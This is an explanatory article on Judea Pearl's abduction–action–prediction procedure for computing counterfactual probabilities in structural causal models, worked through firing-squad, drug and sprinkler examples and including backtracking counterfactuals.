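# Evaluating counterfactuals by abduction, action and prediction, and why abduction is the hardest step

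## Structural causal models and counterfactual questions

A counterfactual is a statement about how things would have gone if some fact had been different, such as "If I had not taken the aspirin, I would still have a headache." People use counterfactuals to assign blame, award damages and learn from mistakes, but nobody can observe the case they describe. In the example, the aspirin was taken. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his doctoral student Alexander Balke, at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a procedure for calculating the probability of a counterfactual. The procedure starts from a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each quantity in a situation depends on its causes, along with probabilities for the influences that the equations leave unexplained.

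Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances that produced what happened, action changes the one thing that is different in the counterfactual, and prediction computes what would have followed. Abduction is usually the hardest step because it tends to need the most computation, the available data may not determine its result, and it assumes hidden variables that some statisticians doubt are real.

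English grammar separates counterfactuals from ordinary conditionals. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences that he credits to the philosopher Ernest Adams. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge the first sentence, people keep the fact that Kennedy died and infer another killer. To judge the second, they imagine history rerun without Oswald shooting, and in that history Kennedy may or may not die.

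### Conditional probability

The conditional probability of A given B, in symbols P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases in which B holds: discard every case without B, then take the share of the remainder that has A. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, give the example of flu, which you probably do not have right now, and which becomes much more probable once your thermometer shows 102 °F. Bayes' rule calculates the change:

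P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

Suppose that 2 per cent of people have flu, and that 80 per cent of people with flu and 4 per cent of everyone else run such a temperature. Then 1.6 per cent of the population has both flu and the fever, about 5.5 per cent has the fever, and the probability of flu given the fever is 1.6 / 5.5, or about 29 per cent. Statisticians call the 2 per cent the prior and the 29 per cent the posterior. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*, Pearl treats such numbers as degrees of belief that data strengthen or weaken. On this view, a single past event can have a probability, such as whether this patient had flu last Tuesday.

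### The model

A structural causal model (SCM), in the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) set out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, has four parts. The exogenous variables, U, are hidden inputs that nothing in the model causes. The endogenous variables, V, are the ones whose values the model accounts for. Each endogenous variable has one equation, and a probability distribution P(u) covers the exogenous variables. The equation for the i-th endogenous variable has the form

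v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the values of its direct causes among the other endogenous variables (its "parents") and u_i for the exogenous inputs that bear on it directly. Such an equation is a mechanism. It runs in one direction, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left, and it contains no chance of its own. All the randomness in the model comes from P(u).

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which someone rolls two dice out of sight and announces only their sum and difference. The dice are the exogenous variables U1 and U2, and the equations are X = U1 + U2 and Y = U1 − U2. The dice values determine X and Y, so if both dice show 1, then X = 2 and Y = 0. Each of the 36 possible rolls has probability 1/36, and six of them are doubles, so the probability that Y = 0 is 1/6.

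As in the dice example, a value u of the exogenous variables fixes the value of every endogenous variable in any SCM without causal loops. We can order the endogenous variables so that causes come before their effects. The first variable has no endogenous causes, so u alone determines it. Each later variable depends only on u and the variables before it, so u determines it too. Someone who knew the equations and u could therefore work out everything that happened, and what would have happened under any change to the equations. If the equations are known, uncertainty about a counterfactual is uncertainty about u.

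### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts the questions people ask of a causal model into three levels, according to what is needed to answer them. The first, seeing, covers what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. The second, doing, covers the effects of actions, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. The third, imagining, covers counterfactuals, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Bareinboim and colleagues call this ordering the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions on a higher one.

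The dice example shows how observing a value differs from setting it. A player who hears that the sum is 2 can be certain that the difference is 0, because only a double 1 gives that sum. If the announcer instead says "2" whatever the dice show, the difference keeps its original distribution, and the probability that it is 0 stays at 1/6. Pearl writes the forced announcement as do(X = 2) to distinguish it from the observation X = 2.

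A medical example shows why the distinction matters. In an invented population from the same chapter, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes a certain drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients survive and 30 per cent of the others. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. In the records, 74 per cent of patients who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if the official withheld it from everyone. The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it mainly to resistant patients, who had better chances anyway.

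Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2 per cent would have lived had they taken it. This is far below the 25 per cent for the population at large, because going without the drug and dying are both signs that a patient lacked resistance. No trial could measure this figure directly, because those patients can no longer be treated. It depends on the model and on what we can infer about the patients' hidden traits from their deaths.

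### What a counterfactual means in the model

Pearl makes "had X been x" precise by replacing the equation for X with the constant x. The resulting submodel, M_x, keeps every other equation and exogenous variable unchanged. The counterfactual Y_x(u), "the value Y would have had in situation u, had X been x", is defined as the solution for Y in M_x given u. For example, if a patient without resistance survived untreated, the same u gives death in the submodel that sets the drug to "taken".

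Deleting the equation X = U1 + U2 also removes a contradiction. Dice showing 3 and 5 have the sum 8, so under that equation the same roll cannot have the sum 2. Once X = 2 replaces the equation, X can be 2 for this roll, and the difference is still −2.

In practice, nobody knows u. People have evidence e, the facts of the actual case, and want the probability that Y would have been y given those facts. Pearl's procedure computes this probability as follows.

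1. Abduction: update the distribution P(u) on the evidence, which gives the posterior P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = x, which gives the submodel M_x.
3. Prediction: compute the probability of Y = y in M_x, using P(u | e) as the distribution over the exogenous variables.

Pearl describes the steps in terms of time. Abduction explains the past in light of the evidence, action changes history just enough to make the antecedent true, and prediction works out what follows. Abduction has to come before action because the evidence usually includes the actual value of X, which has probability zero in the submodel and so cannot be conditioned on there.

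### The word "abduction"

Pearl took the word "abduction" from philosophy. In the schema of the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), reproduced in the chapter *Abduction*, we observe a surprising fact, notice that it would be a matter of course if some hypothesis were true, and so have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this sense, in which explanatory reasoning generates hypotheses, from the modern one, in which it justifies them. The modern sense is also called "inference to the best explanation". Douven (2025) points out in *Supplement to Abduction* that Peirce's writings on abduction never refer to a best explanation, although people often attribute the idea to him.

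Abduction in Pearl's procedure gives a probability for each possible value of u. It doesn't generate hypotheses, because the model already lists those values, and it doesn't select one. A story from Balke and Pearl's 1995 paper *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* shows why it matters that abduction doesn't settle on a single explanation. A captain signals a firing squad to release a prisoner, but the prisoner dies. Two explanations need only one abnormal event each: a rifleman, Bob, fired by accident, or the prisoner died of fright. The prisoner would have lived if Bob had not fired under the first explanation, but not under the second.

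Balke and Pearl use rough plausibility instead of numbers in this example and adopt the answer that goes with the likelier explanation, which is close to inference to the best explanation. If the accident is twice as probable as the fright, and we ignore rarer combinations, the best explanation alone implies that the prisoner would have lived. The posterior puts 2/3 on the accident and 1/3 on the fright, so the probability that the prisoner would have lived is 2/3. A court deciding on Bob's liability would want to know about the 1/3 probability that the prisoner would have died anyway.

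### Where the procedure came from

The idea of representing an intervention by altering an equation comes from econometrics. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and credit Robert Strotz and Herman Wold with making it explicit in 1960 under the name "wiping out". Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher brought causal equations to the philosophy of counterfactuals in "Cause and Counterfactual", published in *Philosophy of Science* in 1966. Their scheme always keeps the causal laws and, when a supposition conflicts with the known facts, gives up some of those facts.

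*Probabilistic Counterfactuals* (Balke and Pearl, 1997) retells an example from Simon and Rescher in which rain and fertiliser affect the size of a wheat crop, which in turn affects the price of wheat. All four agree that if last year's crop had been smaller, the price would have been higher. Simon and Rescher also thought it perfectly idiomatic to add that there would have been less rain or less fertiliser. Balke and Pearl reject this addition. On their reading, some outside force shrinks the crop and the rain stays the same. Their reason is practical: if rain also affected the price by another route, a supposition that changed the rain would mix that effect with the effect of the crop.

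Pearl later judged that Simon and Rescher came close to his definition but lacked the wiping-out operation, and so could not reconcile an observed value of X with a contrary supposition about it. He and Balke had been slightly less critical in 1995, when they called their own answer in a simple deterministic case "essentially the same" as Simon and Rescher's. They claimed that removing equations had the advantages of working for systems whose variables influence one another in a loop, such as price and demand, and of allowing computation with ordinary methods of probabilistic inference.

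The procedure took shape within a few years. Pearl has said that he got the key idea from a 1991 lecture in Uppsala, where the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed a slide of how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. In 1994 Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, treated the antecedent as an external action and argued that the hidden variables keep the same values in the actual and the hypothetical world. This assumption lets evidence about the actual world count as evidence about the hypothetical one. Their 1995 paper set out the three steps for structural equations, without yet naming them, and Pearl's *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009) gave the theory its standard form.

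The philosopher David Lewis had already proposed in 1973 that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its antecedent holds. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Kit Fine objected that Lewis's rule seems to make "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started" false, because a world in which someone had disconnected the switch and no war came looks much more like ours than a world in ruins. For Pearl the sentence is true, because disconnecting the switch is an extra change that pressing the button does not require. He grants that his procedure can be restated in Lewis's terms, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar.

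Researchers still disagree about whether any of this needs its own formalism. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell hold that the traditional language of statistics cannot express causal questions. *Position* (2025), which defends probabilistic modelling as sufficient for causal inference, replies that they use "statistical" too narrowly, to cover only associations among observed variables. It treats SCMs and the do-operator as convenient notation and argues that one can answer counterfactual questions by "writing down the probability of everything". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since an SCM is already a probability model that includes the hidden variables. A modeller who drops Pearl's notation still has to include those variables in "everything" and update them on the evidence, which is abduction.

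## The three steps worked through on one example

Pearl's procedure fits into one formula. It appears as Theorem 7.1.7 in *The Logic of Structure-Based Counterfactuals*, the seventh chapter of his book *Causality*, and it gives the probability that Y would have been y, had X been x, in light of the evidence e:

P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ P(u | e), summed over every u for which Y_x(u) = y

The probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given the evidence e, is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the exogenous values u for which Y equals y in the submodel M_x. Abduction gives P(u | e), action gives M_x, and prediction consists of computing Y_x(u) for each u and then the sum.

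Pearl gives the main line of the proof in *Probabilities of causation* (1999). By the definition of conditional probability, P(Y_x = y | e) is the joint probability of e and Y_x = y, divided by P(e). Each u determines both whether e occurs and the value of Y_x, so the numerator is the sum of P(u) over the values of u for which e occurs and Y_x(u) = y. Dividing each term by P(e) turns P(u) into P(u | e). Any u that contradicts the evidence has a posterior probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. For continuous exogenous variables, an integral replaces the sum.

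### A firing squad that follows orders

Pearl's usual illustration is a firing squad, simpler than the one in which the prisoner might have died of fright. In the version that Pearl, in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* (1999), sets out, a court may or may not order an execution, a captain signals if the court gives the order, and two riflemen, A and B, shoot if the captain signals. Either bullet kills. Write U for the order, C for the signal, A and B for the two shots, and D for the prisoner's death. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The equations are:

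- C = U
- A = C
- B = C
- D = A or B

The prisoner is dead, and we want to know whether he would have died if A had not fired. In the abduction step, we infer from his death that the order was given (U = 1), because somebody must have fired, the riflemen fire only on a signal, and the captain signals only on an order. In the action step, we replace the equation A = C with A = 0. In the prediction step, we keep U = 1 and find that the captain signals, A does not fire, B does, and the prisoner still dies.

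Pearl also writes the argument as a single set of equations, with a star on each variable of the hypothetical case: C* = U, A* = 0, B* = C*, D* = A* or B*. U has no star because the supposition about A does not change the court's decision. The reasoning goes backwards from D to U in the original equations, then forwards from U to D* in the starred ones. The original and starred equations share only U, so the prisoner's death is evidence about the hypothetical case only through U.

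### A nervous rifleman

Abduction was easy there because only one value of U fits the evidence. To make U uncertain, Pearl supposes that A may also pull the trigger out of nervousness. The variable W is 1 if A is nervous, whatever the court decides. A's equation becomes A = C or W, and the other equations stay the same. The court orders the execution with probability p, and A is nervous with probability q. Pearl leaves p and q as letters, but this example uses p = 0.7 and q = 0.1.

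The u of the theorem is now the pair (U, W), which has four possible values. Since U and W are independent, the prior probability of each pair is the product of the probabilities of its two values. For example, the prior probability of an order and a calm rifleman is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

| Order U | Nerves W | Prior | What happens | Posterior, given the death | Had A not fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
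| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | nobody fires, prisoner lives | 0 | lives |
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | only A fires, prisoner dies | 0.041 | lives |
| 1 | 0 | 0.63 | both fire, prisoner dies | 0.863 | dies |
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | both fire, prisoner dies | 0.096 | dies |

Abduction uses the prisoner's death, D = 1. He would be alive if there had been no order and no nerves, so we rule out that row. The remaining three rows have a total prior probability of 0.03 + 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.73. Dividing each row's prior by 0.73 gives the posterior.

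Action replaces A's equation with A = 0. W now affects nothing, because it entered the model only through that equation.

In the prediction step, we run the submodel for each row. With A silent, the prisoner dies if B fires, and B fires only if the court gave the order. So he lives only in the row with nerves and no order, and the probability that he would be alive had A not fired is 0.041.

We don't need to know which of the two rows where both riflemen fire is the actual one, because B's bullet alone would have killed the prisoner in either. In another of Pearl's examples, the season determines whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, and either rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet and slippery. Somebody sees a slippery pavement and a running sprinkler. The season must be spring or summer, though we can't tell which. It doesn't rain in either, so the pavement would certainly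 not have been slippery had the sprinkler been off.

In symbols, the firing-squad answer is (1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q), the probability of nerves without an order divided by the probability of a death. It depends heavily on p. If the court ordered executions 1 per cent of the time, the answer would be 0.099 / 0.109, or about 0.91. Pearl calls this kind of quantity the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the effect would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. He connects it to the common legal standard under which a plaintiff wins if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the damage. By that standard, A's shot caused the death if the court seldom orders executions, but not if it usually does. The verdict changes even though A is the same in both cases, because abduction starts from P(u). A modeller who gets P(u) wrong can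 therefore get the wrong verdict from correct equations.

### Seeing, doing and imagining a silent rifle

"A did not fire" can enter the calculation in three ways, and each gives a different probability that the prisoner is alive.

Suppose first that a witness who knows nothing about the outcome reports that A did not fire. A always fires if there is a signal or if A is nervous, so there was no signal and A was not nervous. B did not fire either, and the prisoner is alive with probability 1.

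Now suppose someone jams A's rifle before the court has ruled, and nobody has any evidence yet. This is do(A = 0) with the prior distribution. The prisoner lives if the court does not order the execution, which has probability 0.3.

Given that the prisoner died, the probability that the prisoner would have survived if A had not fired is 0.041. This is lower than 0.3, the probability without knowledge of the death, because the death raises the probability of an order from 0.7 to 0.70 / 0.73, or 0.959. If there was an order, B's bullet would have killed the prisoner anyway.

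In a story told by Balke and Pearl, two prison guards, Dave and Scott, see from a window that a rifleman called Bob has fired. Dave infers that the captain signalled, and adds that the prisoner would have died even if Bob had not fired. Scott objects that if Bob had not fired, the captain could not have signalled, so nobody would have fired and the prisoner would be alive. Scott's reasoning would be right if the guards had seen Bob hold his fire, but they saw him shoot, and their inference that the captain signalled still holds when they imagine Bob refusing.

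Balke and Pearl concede that people sometimes use counterfactuals in Scott's way, and that treating the antecedent as an intervention is a controversial choice for counterfactuals in general. They defend it with an example about control. The prisoner's wife would not bribe Bob to hold his fire, because she knows the other riflemen would still shoot. The numbers above support her reasoning. Before the court rules, the prisoner's chance of survival is 0.27, and a successful bribe to A would raise it only to 0.30. Someone who took the witness's figure of 1 as the effect of the bribe would therefore pay far too much for it.

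The 0.3 for the jammed rifle would apply equally to the next prisoner if the court's habits stay the same, while the counterfactual's 0.041 concerns this prisoner on the day he died. Pearl illustrates the difference with a bet. Somebody bets a dollar on heads and wins without seeing the coin. The win shows that the coin landed heads, so "had I bet tails, I would have lost" is certainly true. But a bet on tails next time could still win, because the coin will be tossed again. Abduction recovers the exogenous values of one occasion, and they help to predict a later one only if they persist.

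### Why abduction needs the joint posterior

The court's order (U) and A's nerves (W) start out independent, so the prior probability of both is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. They become dependent once we learn that the prisoner is dead. The posterior probability is 0.959 for an order and 0.10 / 0.73 = 0.137 for nerves. If the two were still independent, the probability of both would be the product of these, 0.131, but the table gives 0.096.

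The dependence arises because an order and nerves are alternative explanations of the same death. If we learn that there was an order, that explains the death, and the probability of nerves falls from 0.137 back to 0.1. If we learn that there was no order, only nerves can explain the death, and their probability rises to 1. Statisticians call this pattern "explaining away". It can appear whenever several exogenous variables contribute to something we observe.

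The dependence doesn't matter for the question about A, because setting A = 0 removes W from the model. The answer is the posterior probability that there was no order, 0.041. The two separate posteriors (0.959 for the order and 0.137 for nerves) are therefore enough to get it right.

The same person would get the wrong answer when asked whether the prisoner would have died had B not fired. Under do(B = 0), the prisoner dies if A fires, which happens if there was an order or A was nervous. At least one of these is true in all three rows of the table that remain after abduction, so death is certain. Multiplying the separate posteriors, however, puts probability 0.041 × 0.863 = 0.035 on "no order and no nerves", the one combination that the observed death excludes, and so gives a probability of death of 0.965.

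The size of the error, 0.035 here, depends on p and q. If orders were as rare as nerves, with p = q = 0.1, the separate posteriors would give a probability of death of about 0.78, while the correct answer would still be 1.

Abduction therefore has to produce a probability for each combination of exogenous values. Thirty independent variables with two values each can be described with 30 numbers before the evidence comes in, but afterwards they may need one number for nearly every combination, which is more than a billion. Pearl warns that this description "may be prohibitively large", and Peña, in the university lecture slides *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, gives the same reason for not calculating P(u | e) explicitly. The twin network, a graph that joins the original and starred equations at the exogenous variables they share, represents the dependence the evidence creates among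 those variables without listing every combination.

### A match, some oxygen and the evidence that counts

Exogenous variables can also be dependent before we observe any evidence. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses a model in which a fire starts if somebody strikes a match and the room has oxygen. Suppose two independent fair coins determine whether the room has oxygen and whether somebody strikes a match. If an experimenter strikes a match every time, a fire starts half the time, because the room has oxygen half the time.

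Now suppose we know that there is no fire, and ask how likely one would have been had somebody struck a match. The absence of fire excludes only "oxygen and match" from the four equally probable combinations. Oxygen is present in one of the remaining three, so the probability is 1/3.

Pearl then lets a single coin decide both, so that there is oxygen exactly when somebody strikes the match. The experiment still produces a fire half the time. But now no fire means that nobody struck the match and there was no oxygen, so striking it would have done nothing, and the counterfactual probability is 0. The chance of oxygen and the effect of striking a match are the same in both models. The answers differ because P(u) gives different probabilities to the combinations of striking and oxygen.

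Pearl's 1/3 needs a correction, though. He presents it as the match's "probability of sufficiency", which he defines as the probability that a cause would have produced an effect, given that both were in fact absent. Here that means there is no fire and nobody struck a match, but his abduction uses only the absence of fire. It therefore includes the combination in which somebody struck a match but the room had no oxygen. Once we add the fact that nobody struck a match, two combinations remain, oxygen is present in one of them, and the answer is 1/2.

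So the right answer is 1/3 for someone who knows only that there is no fire, and 1/2 for someone who also knows that nobody struck a match. The evidence e in the theorem has to contain everything known about the case that bears on the exogenous variables. In the firing squad example, adding "A fired" to the evidence would change nothing, because A fires in every row in which the prisoner dies.

### Why the evidence comes before the change

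Poole and Mackworth, in the *Counterfactual Reasoning* section of their artificial intelligence textbook, distinguish intervening and then observing from observing and then intervening. In counterfactuals, the observation comes first, so the evidence comes from the world before the intervention.

In the firing squad example, we get the wrong answer if we set A = 0 before conditioning on the prisoner's death. In the submodel, he dies only if B fires, and B fires only on an order, so his death implies that U = 1. The probability that he is alive is then 0 instead of 0.041, because the calculation assumes he died in the same scenario where we want to know whether he would die.

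The reversed calculation is a correct answer to a different question. Suppose that somebody jammed A's rifle the night before, and we hear in the morning that the prisoner died anyway. Since A could not fire, B must have shot him on the court's order, so the chance that the captain signalled is 1. In the original story it is 0.959, because A's rifle worked and the prisoner may have died from A's nervous shot without any order.

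The order of abduction and action sometimes makes no difference. Pearl also claims that, in the obedient firing squad, if A shoots of his own accord when the captain has not signalled, B will hold his fire but the prisoner will still die. The evidence here is that the captain has not signalled. A's decision does not affect the signal, and the equation for C is the same in the model and the submodel, so "no signal" selects the same values of u in both. We can therefore condition before or after changing A's equation. The order does matter when the evidence is the prisoner's death, which selects three rows of the table in the original model with the nervous rifleman but only two in the submodel with A = 0.

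Pearl distinguishes predicting the effect of an action from evaluating a counterfactual by whether the antecedent might affect the known facts. If it cannot, we can add the facts directly to the submodel and calculate forward. If it might, as with a death that might not have happened, we have to use the original equations to work out what the facts imply about u, and carry only that over to the submodel. Most counterfactuals people say are of the second kind. For example, "He would be alive if A had not fired" presupposes that he is dead and that A's shot could have made the difference.

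We can write down the submodel first, as long as we calculate P(u | e), the updated distribution of the exogenous variables, from the unmodified equations. We can then use this distribution in the submodel because, as Peña states, we assume that the hypothetical action does not alter it. In the firing squad, supposing that A did not fire leaves the probability of an order at 0.959. Scott, the guard at the window, violated this assumption when he concluded that the captain would not have signaled if Bob had held his fire.

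## Action and prediction: changing an equation and computing forward

Abduction produces a probability for every combination of exogenous values. Action then edits the equations, and prediction runs that distribution through them. Both steps are easy to carry out, but there is a dispute over whether evaluating a counterfactual should involve editing an equation at all.

### The edit

Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, compare an intervention to grounding a wire in a logic circuit. An OR gate normally sets the wire's value from its inputs. Connecting the wire to ground sets its value to 0 whatever the inputs are, and every other gate works as before. In the model, this means replacing the equation x_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i) with x_i = 0. The other equations stay the same because people ordinarily take an instruction to change only what it mentions. Galles and Pearl's example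 is a child who, when told to clean his face, doesn't ask for a razor or jump into the swimming pool.

Their model of the slippery pavement has five equations:

- season = u1
- rain = f2(season, u2)
- sprinkler = f3(season, u3)
- wet = f4(rain, sprinkler, u4)
- slippery = f5(wet, u5)

Turning the sprinkler on replaces the third equation with "sprinkler = on". In the causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, this removes the arrows from the season and u3 into the sprinkler but keeps the arrow from the sprinkler to the wet pavement.

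Apart from the sprinkler X itself, the edit can change only X's descendants, the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards. Here these are "wet" and "slippery". Every other variable keeps its equation and its u. None of its causes is X or a descendant of X, since it would then be a descendant itself. Computing causes before effects, we therefore find that its inputs, and hence its value, are unchanged.

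*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a numerical example with the equations X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and subtraction gives the exogenous values U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. To find what would have happened had Y been 3, we replace the second equation with Y = 3. X stays at 1, because Y does not affect it, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

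### Several variables and new mechanisms

An antecedent can set several variables. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) gives the rule that each variable in the antecedent has its equation replaced by the constant assigned to it, and every other variable keeps its old equation. In the example, if X had been 0 and Y had been 3, Z would have been 0 + 3 − 1 = 2.

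A causal model describes many actions with a few equations. The obedient firing squad has four endogenous variables with two values each. An intervention can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible interventions, counting the one that does nothing. The modeller writes four equations and never has to list the interventions. Galles and Pearl regard this as what separates their treatment of actions from those in control theory and decision analysis.

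Replacing equations works for antecedents joined by "and" but not for those joined by "or". Balke and Pearl exclude the sentence "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian", because both composers could have been French instead. The antecedent doesn't determine which equations to replace, or what to replace them with. Galles and Pearl suggest reading do(A or B) as "do(A) or do(B)", but this doesn't settle which of the two actions would have been taken.

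An intervention can also replace a mechanism with a new one. Galles and Pearl mention this only in a footnote, where they say that actions of the form "do X = x if Z = z" are straightforward to formalise. Suppose the owner of the sprinkler had fitted a rain sensor. The third equation becomes "sprinkler = on if there is no rain, off otherwise". The arrow from the season disappears and a new one runs from rain to the sprinkler. On a dry summer day with the sprinkler running, the pavement would have been just as wet with the sensor, but dry with the sprinkler switched off. The new equation may use any variables as causes, as long as the edited set of equations still has a solution.

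Replacing an equation with a new mechanism can require abduction to recover more than replacing it with a constant does. Setting Y to 3 makes U_Y irrelevant, since U_Y entered the model only through the equation for Y. If we instead replace that equation with Y = 2X + U_Y, we need to know that U_Y was 1 to find that Y would have been 3. The two changes happen to give the same Y and Z in this case.

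### Three properties of counterfactuals

Y_xw(u) is the value Y would have in situation u if we set X = x and W = w. Galles and Pearl identify three properties that hold in every causal model whose equations, before and after any intervention, have exactly one solution for each u.

- Effectiveness: X_xw(u) = x. Had we switched the sprinkler on, it would have been on.
- Composition: if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u). Had Y been 3 in the numerical example, X would have been 1, so setting Y to 3 and X to 1 together still gives Z = 3.
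- Reversibility: if Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y. If fixing a price at 10 makes demand 100, and fixing demand at 100 makes the price 10, then demand is 100 when nobody fixes anything.

Composition includes the case of setting a variable to the value it already had. In the numerical example, setting Y to 2 leaves Z at 2. Models that edit images can violate this property, so researchers use it to test them.

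Reversibility adds something to composition only when variables influence each other in a loop. Without loops, at most one of Y and W can affect the other, and reversibility follows from composition. We can check the price example, which has a loop, with the equations demand = 120 − 2 × price and price = demand / 10. Their only solution is a demand of 100 and a price of 10.

Galles and Pearl's counterexample to reversibility is a pair of players who each copy the other's last move. Forcing either player to cooperate makes the other cooperate, but without forcing, both may keep defecting. Galles and Pearl attribute this failure to the description of the situation, which omits the players' previous moves. When u includes those moves, there is one solution again and reversibility holds.

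*An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) showed that composition and effectiveness are complete for models without loops, meaning that every general law about counterfactuals in these models follows from the two. The proof assumed that the causal order of the variables is known. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* removed that assumption and extended the result to models with loops, where reversibility becomes one of the axioms.

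### What the two steps cost

The action step changes one equation for each variable in the antecedent. Prediction then adds up P(u | e) over all the values of u that give Y = y in the edited model, and the number of such values can be enormous. But we can estimate the sum by simulation. We draw a value of u from P(u | e), solve the edited equations in causal order, and record whether Y = y. After n draws, the share with Y = y estimates the probability of the counterfactual.

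An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 tells us how many draws are enough. If the draws are independent, the probability that the estimate misses the true value by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nε²)

To keep the error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, we set ε = 0.01 and require the expression to be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,444.4, so 18,445 draws are enough.

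The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of variables, though a bigger model takes longer to solve for each draw. With 1,000 equations, the whole estimate takes about 18 million evaluations, which a laptop can do quickly if the equations are simple. Different antecedents can reuse the same draws. To keep 95 per cent confidence that a hundred estimates are all within 0.01, we replace 40 with 4,000 in the logarithm, which raises the number of draws only to 41,471.

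Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many draws. The bound is on the absolute error, which can be large relative to a small probability. For the nervous rifleman's probability of 0.041, an error of 0.01 is about a quarter of the answer.

A more serious limitation is that Hoeffding's inequality assumes draws from the correct posterior. If the abduction step gives too much probability to one explanation of the evidence, extra draws bring the estimate closer to the wrong number. Simulation takes little compute only after someone has obtained P(u | e) or a way to sample from it.

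### Keeping every equation

In a deterministic world, such as an SCM with u fixed, an event that happened could have failed to happen only if a law had been broken or the background had been different. Pearl's action step assumes the first. Scott, the prison guard who thought that the captain could not have signalled if Bob had held his fire, assumed the second. Philosophers call his reasoning backtracking because it goes from the antecedent back to its causes.

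von Kügelgen and colleagues give backtracking a general definition for SCMs. It keeps all the equations and gives the hypothetical world its own exogenous values, u*. A new ingredient, the backtracking conditional P_B(u* | u), specifies how probable each u* is as an alternative to the actual u, and would normally favour values close to u. The procedure again has three steps.

1. Cross-world abduction: start from P(u) × P_B(u* | u), the joint distribution of actual and hypothetical exogenous values. Keep only the pairs in which u produces the evidence and u* produces the antecedent, and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1.
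2. Marginalisation: add up over u, which leaves a distribution over u* alone.
3. Prediction: run the unchanged equations on u*.

In the numerical example, "had Y been 3" now requires U_X + U_Y to equal 3 instead of 2. The extra 1 can come from U_X, U_Y or both, and Z depends on how it is split between them.

| Reading of "had Y been 3" | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention: replace the equation for Y | 1 | 3 |
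| Backtracking: only U_Y changes | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: only U_X changes | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking: both change by 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Ignore the actual case, observe Y = 3 | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on the actual values to choose among the backtracking rows. If r is the variance of U_X divided by the variance of U_Y in this distribution, the average of Z is 3 + r / (1 + r), which moves from 3 to 4 as changes in U_X become easier relative to changes in U_Y. The last row of the table corresponds to another possible choice, P_B(u* | u) = P(u*), which makes the hypothetical world independent of the actual one.

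Backtracking therefore makes abduction harder. The posterior covers pairs of exogenous values, so 30 hidden variables become 60, and it must be conditioned on the antecedent as well as the evidence. A counterfactual has no answer if the equations rule out its antecedent. For example, if the model contains Y = X, backtracking can't reach a world where X and Y differ.

Backtracking needs less knowledge of the mechanisms, because its answers depend only on which values of V each u produces. For example, X causes Y in the model X = U, Y = X; Y causes X in the model Y = U, X = Y; and neither causes the other in the model X = U, Y = U. All three models give identical backtracking answers, because X and Y both equal U in each. Someone deciding whether to change X in order to change Y would need to know which model is true.

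### The nearest alternative past

The main choice in backtracking is P_B, and *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, November 2026) proposes a rule for constructing it. Among all distributions over u* that make the antecedent certain under the unchanged equations, the rule selects the one closest to the posterior P(u | e) by the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies such movements.

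In symbols, if M is the set of u* that produce the antecedent, they choose the distribution q on M that minimises

W₂²(P(u | e), q)

where W₂² is the smallest average squared distance over which one can move the probability of P(u | e) to form q. The solution is simple to describe: move each possible u to the nearest point of M. In the numerical example the posterior is the single point (1, 1, −1). The nearest point at which U_X + U_Y = 3 is (1.5, 1.5, −1), so Z would have been 3.5.

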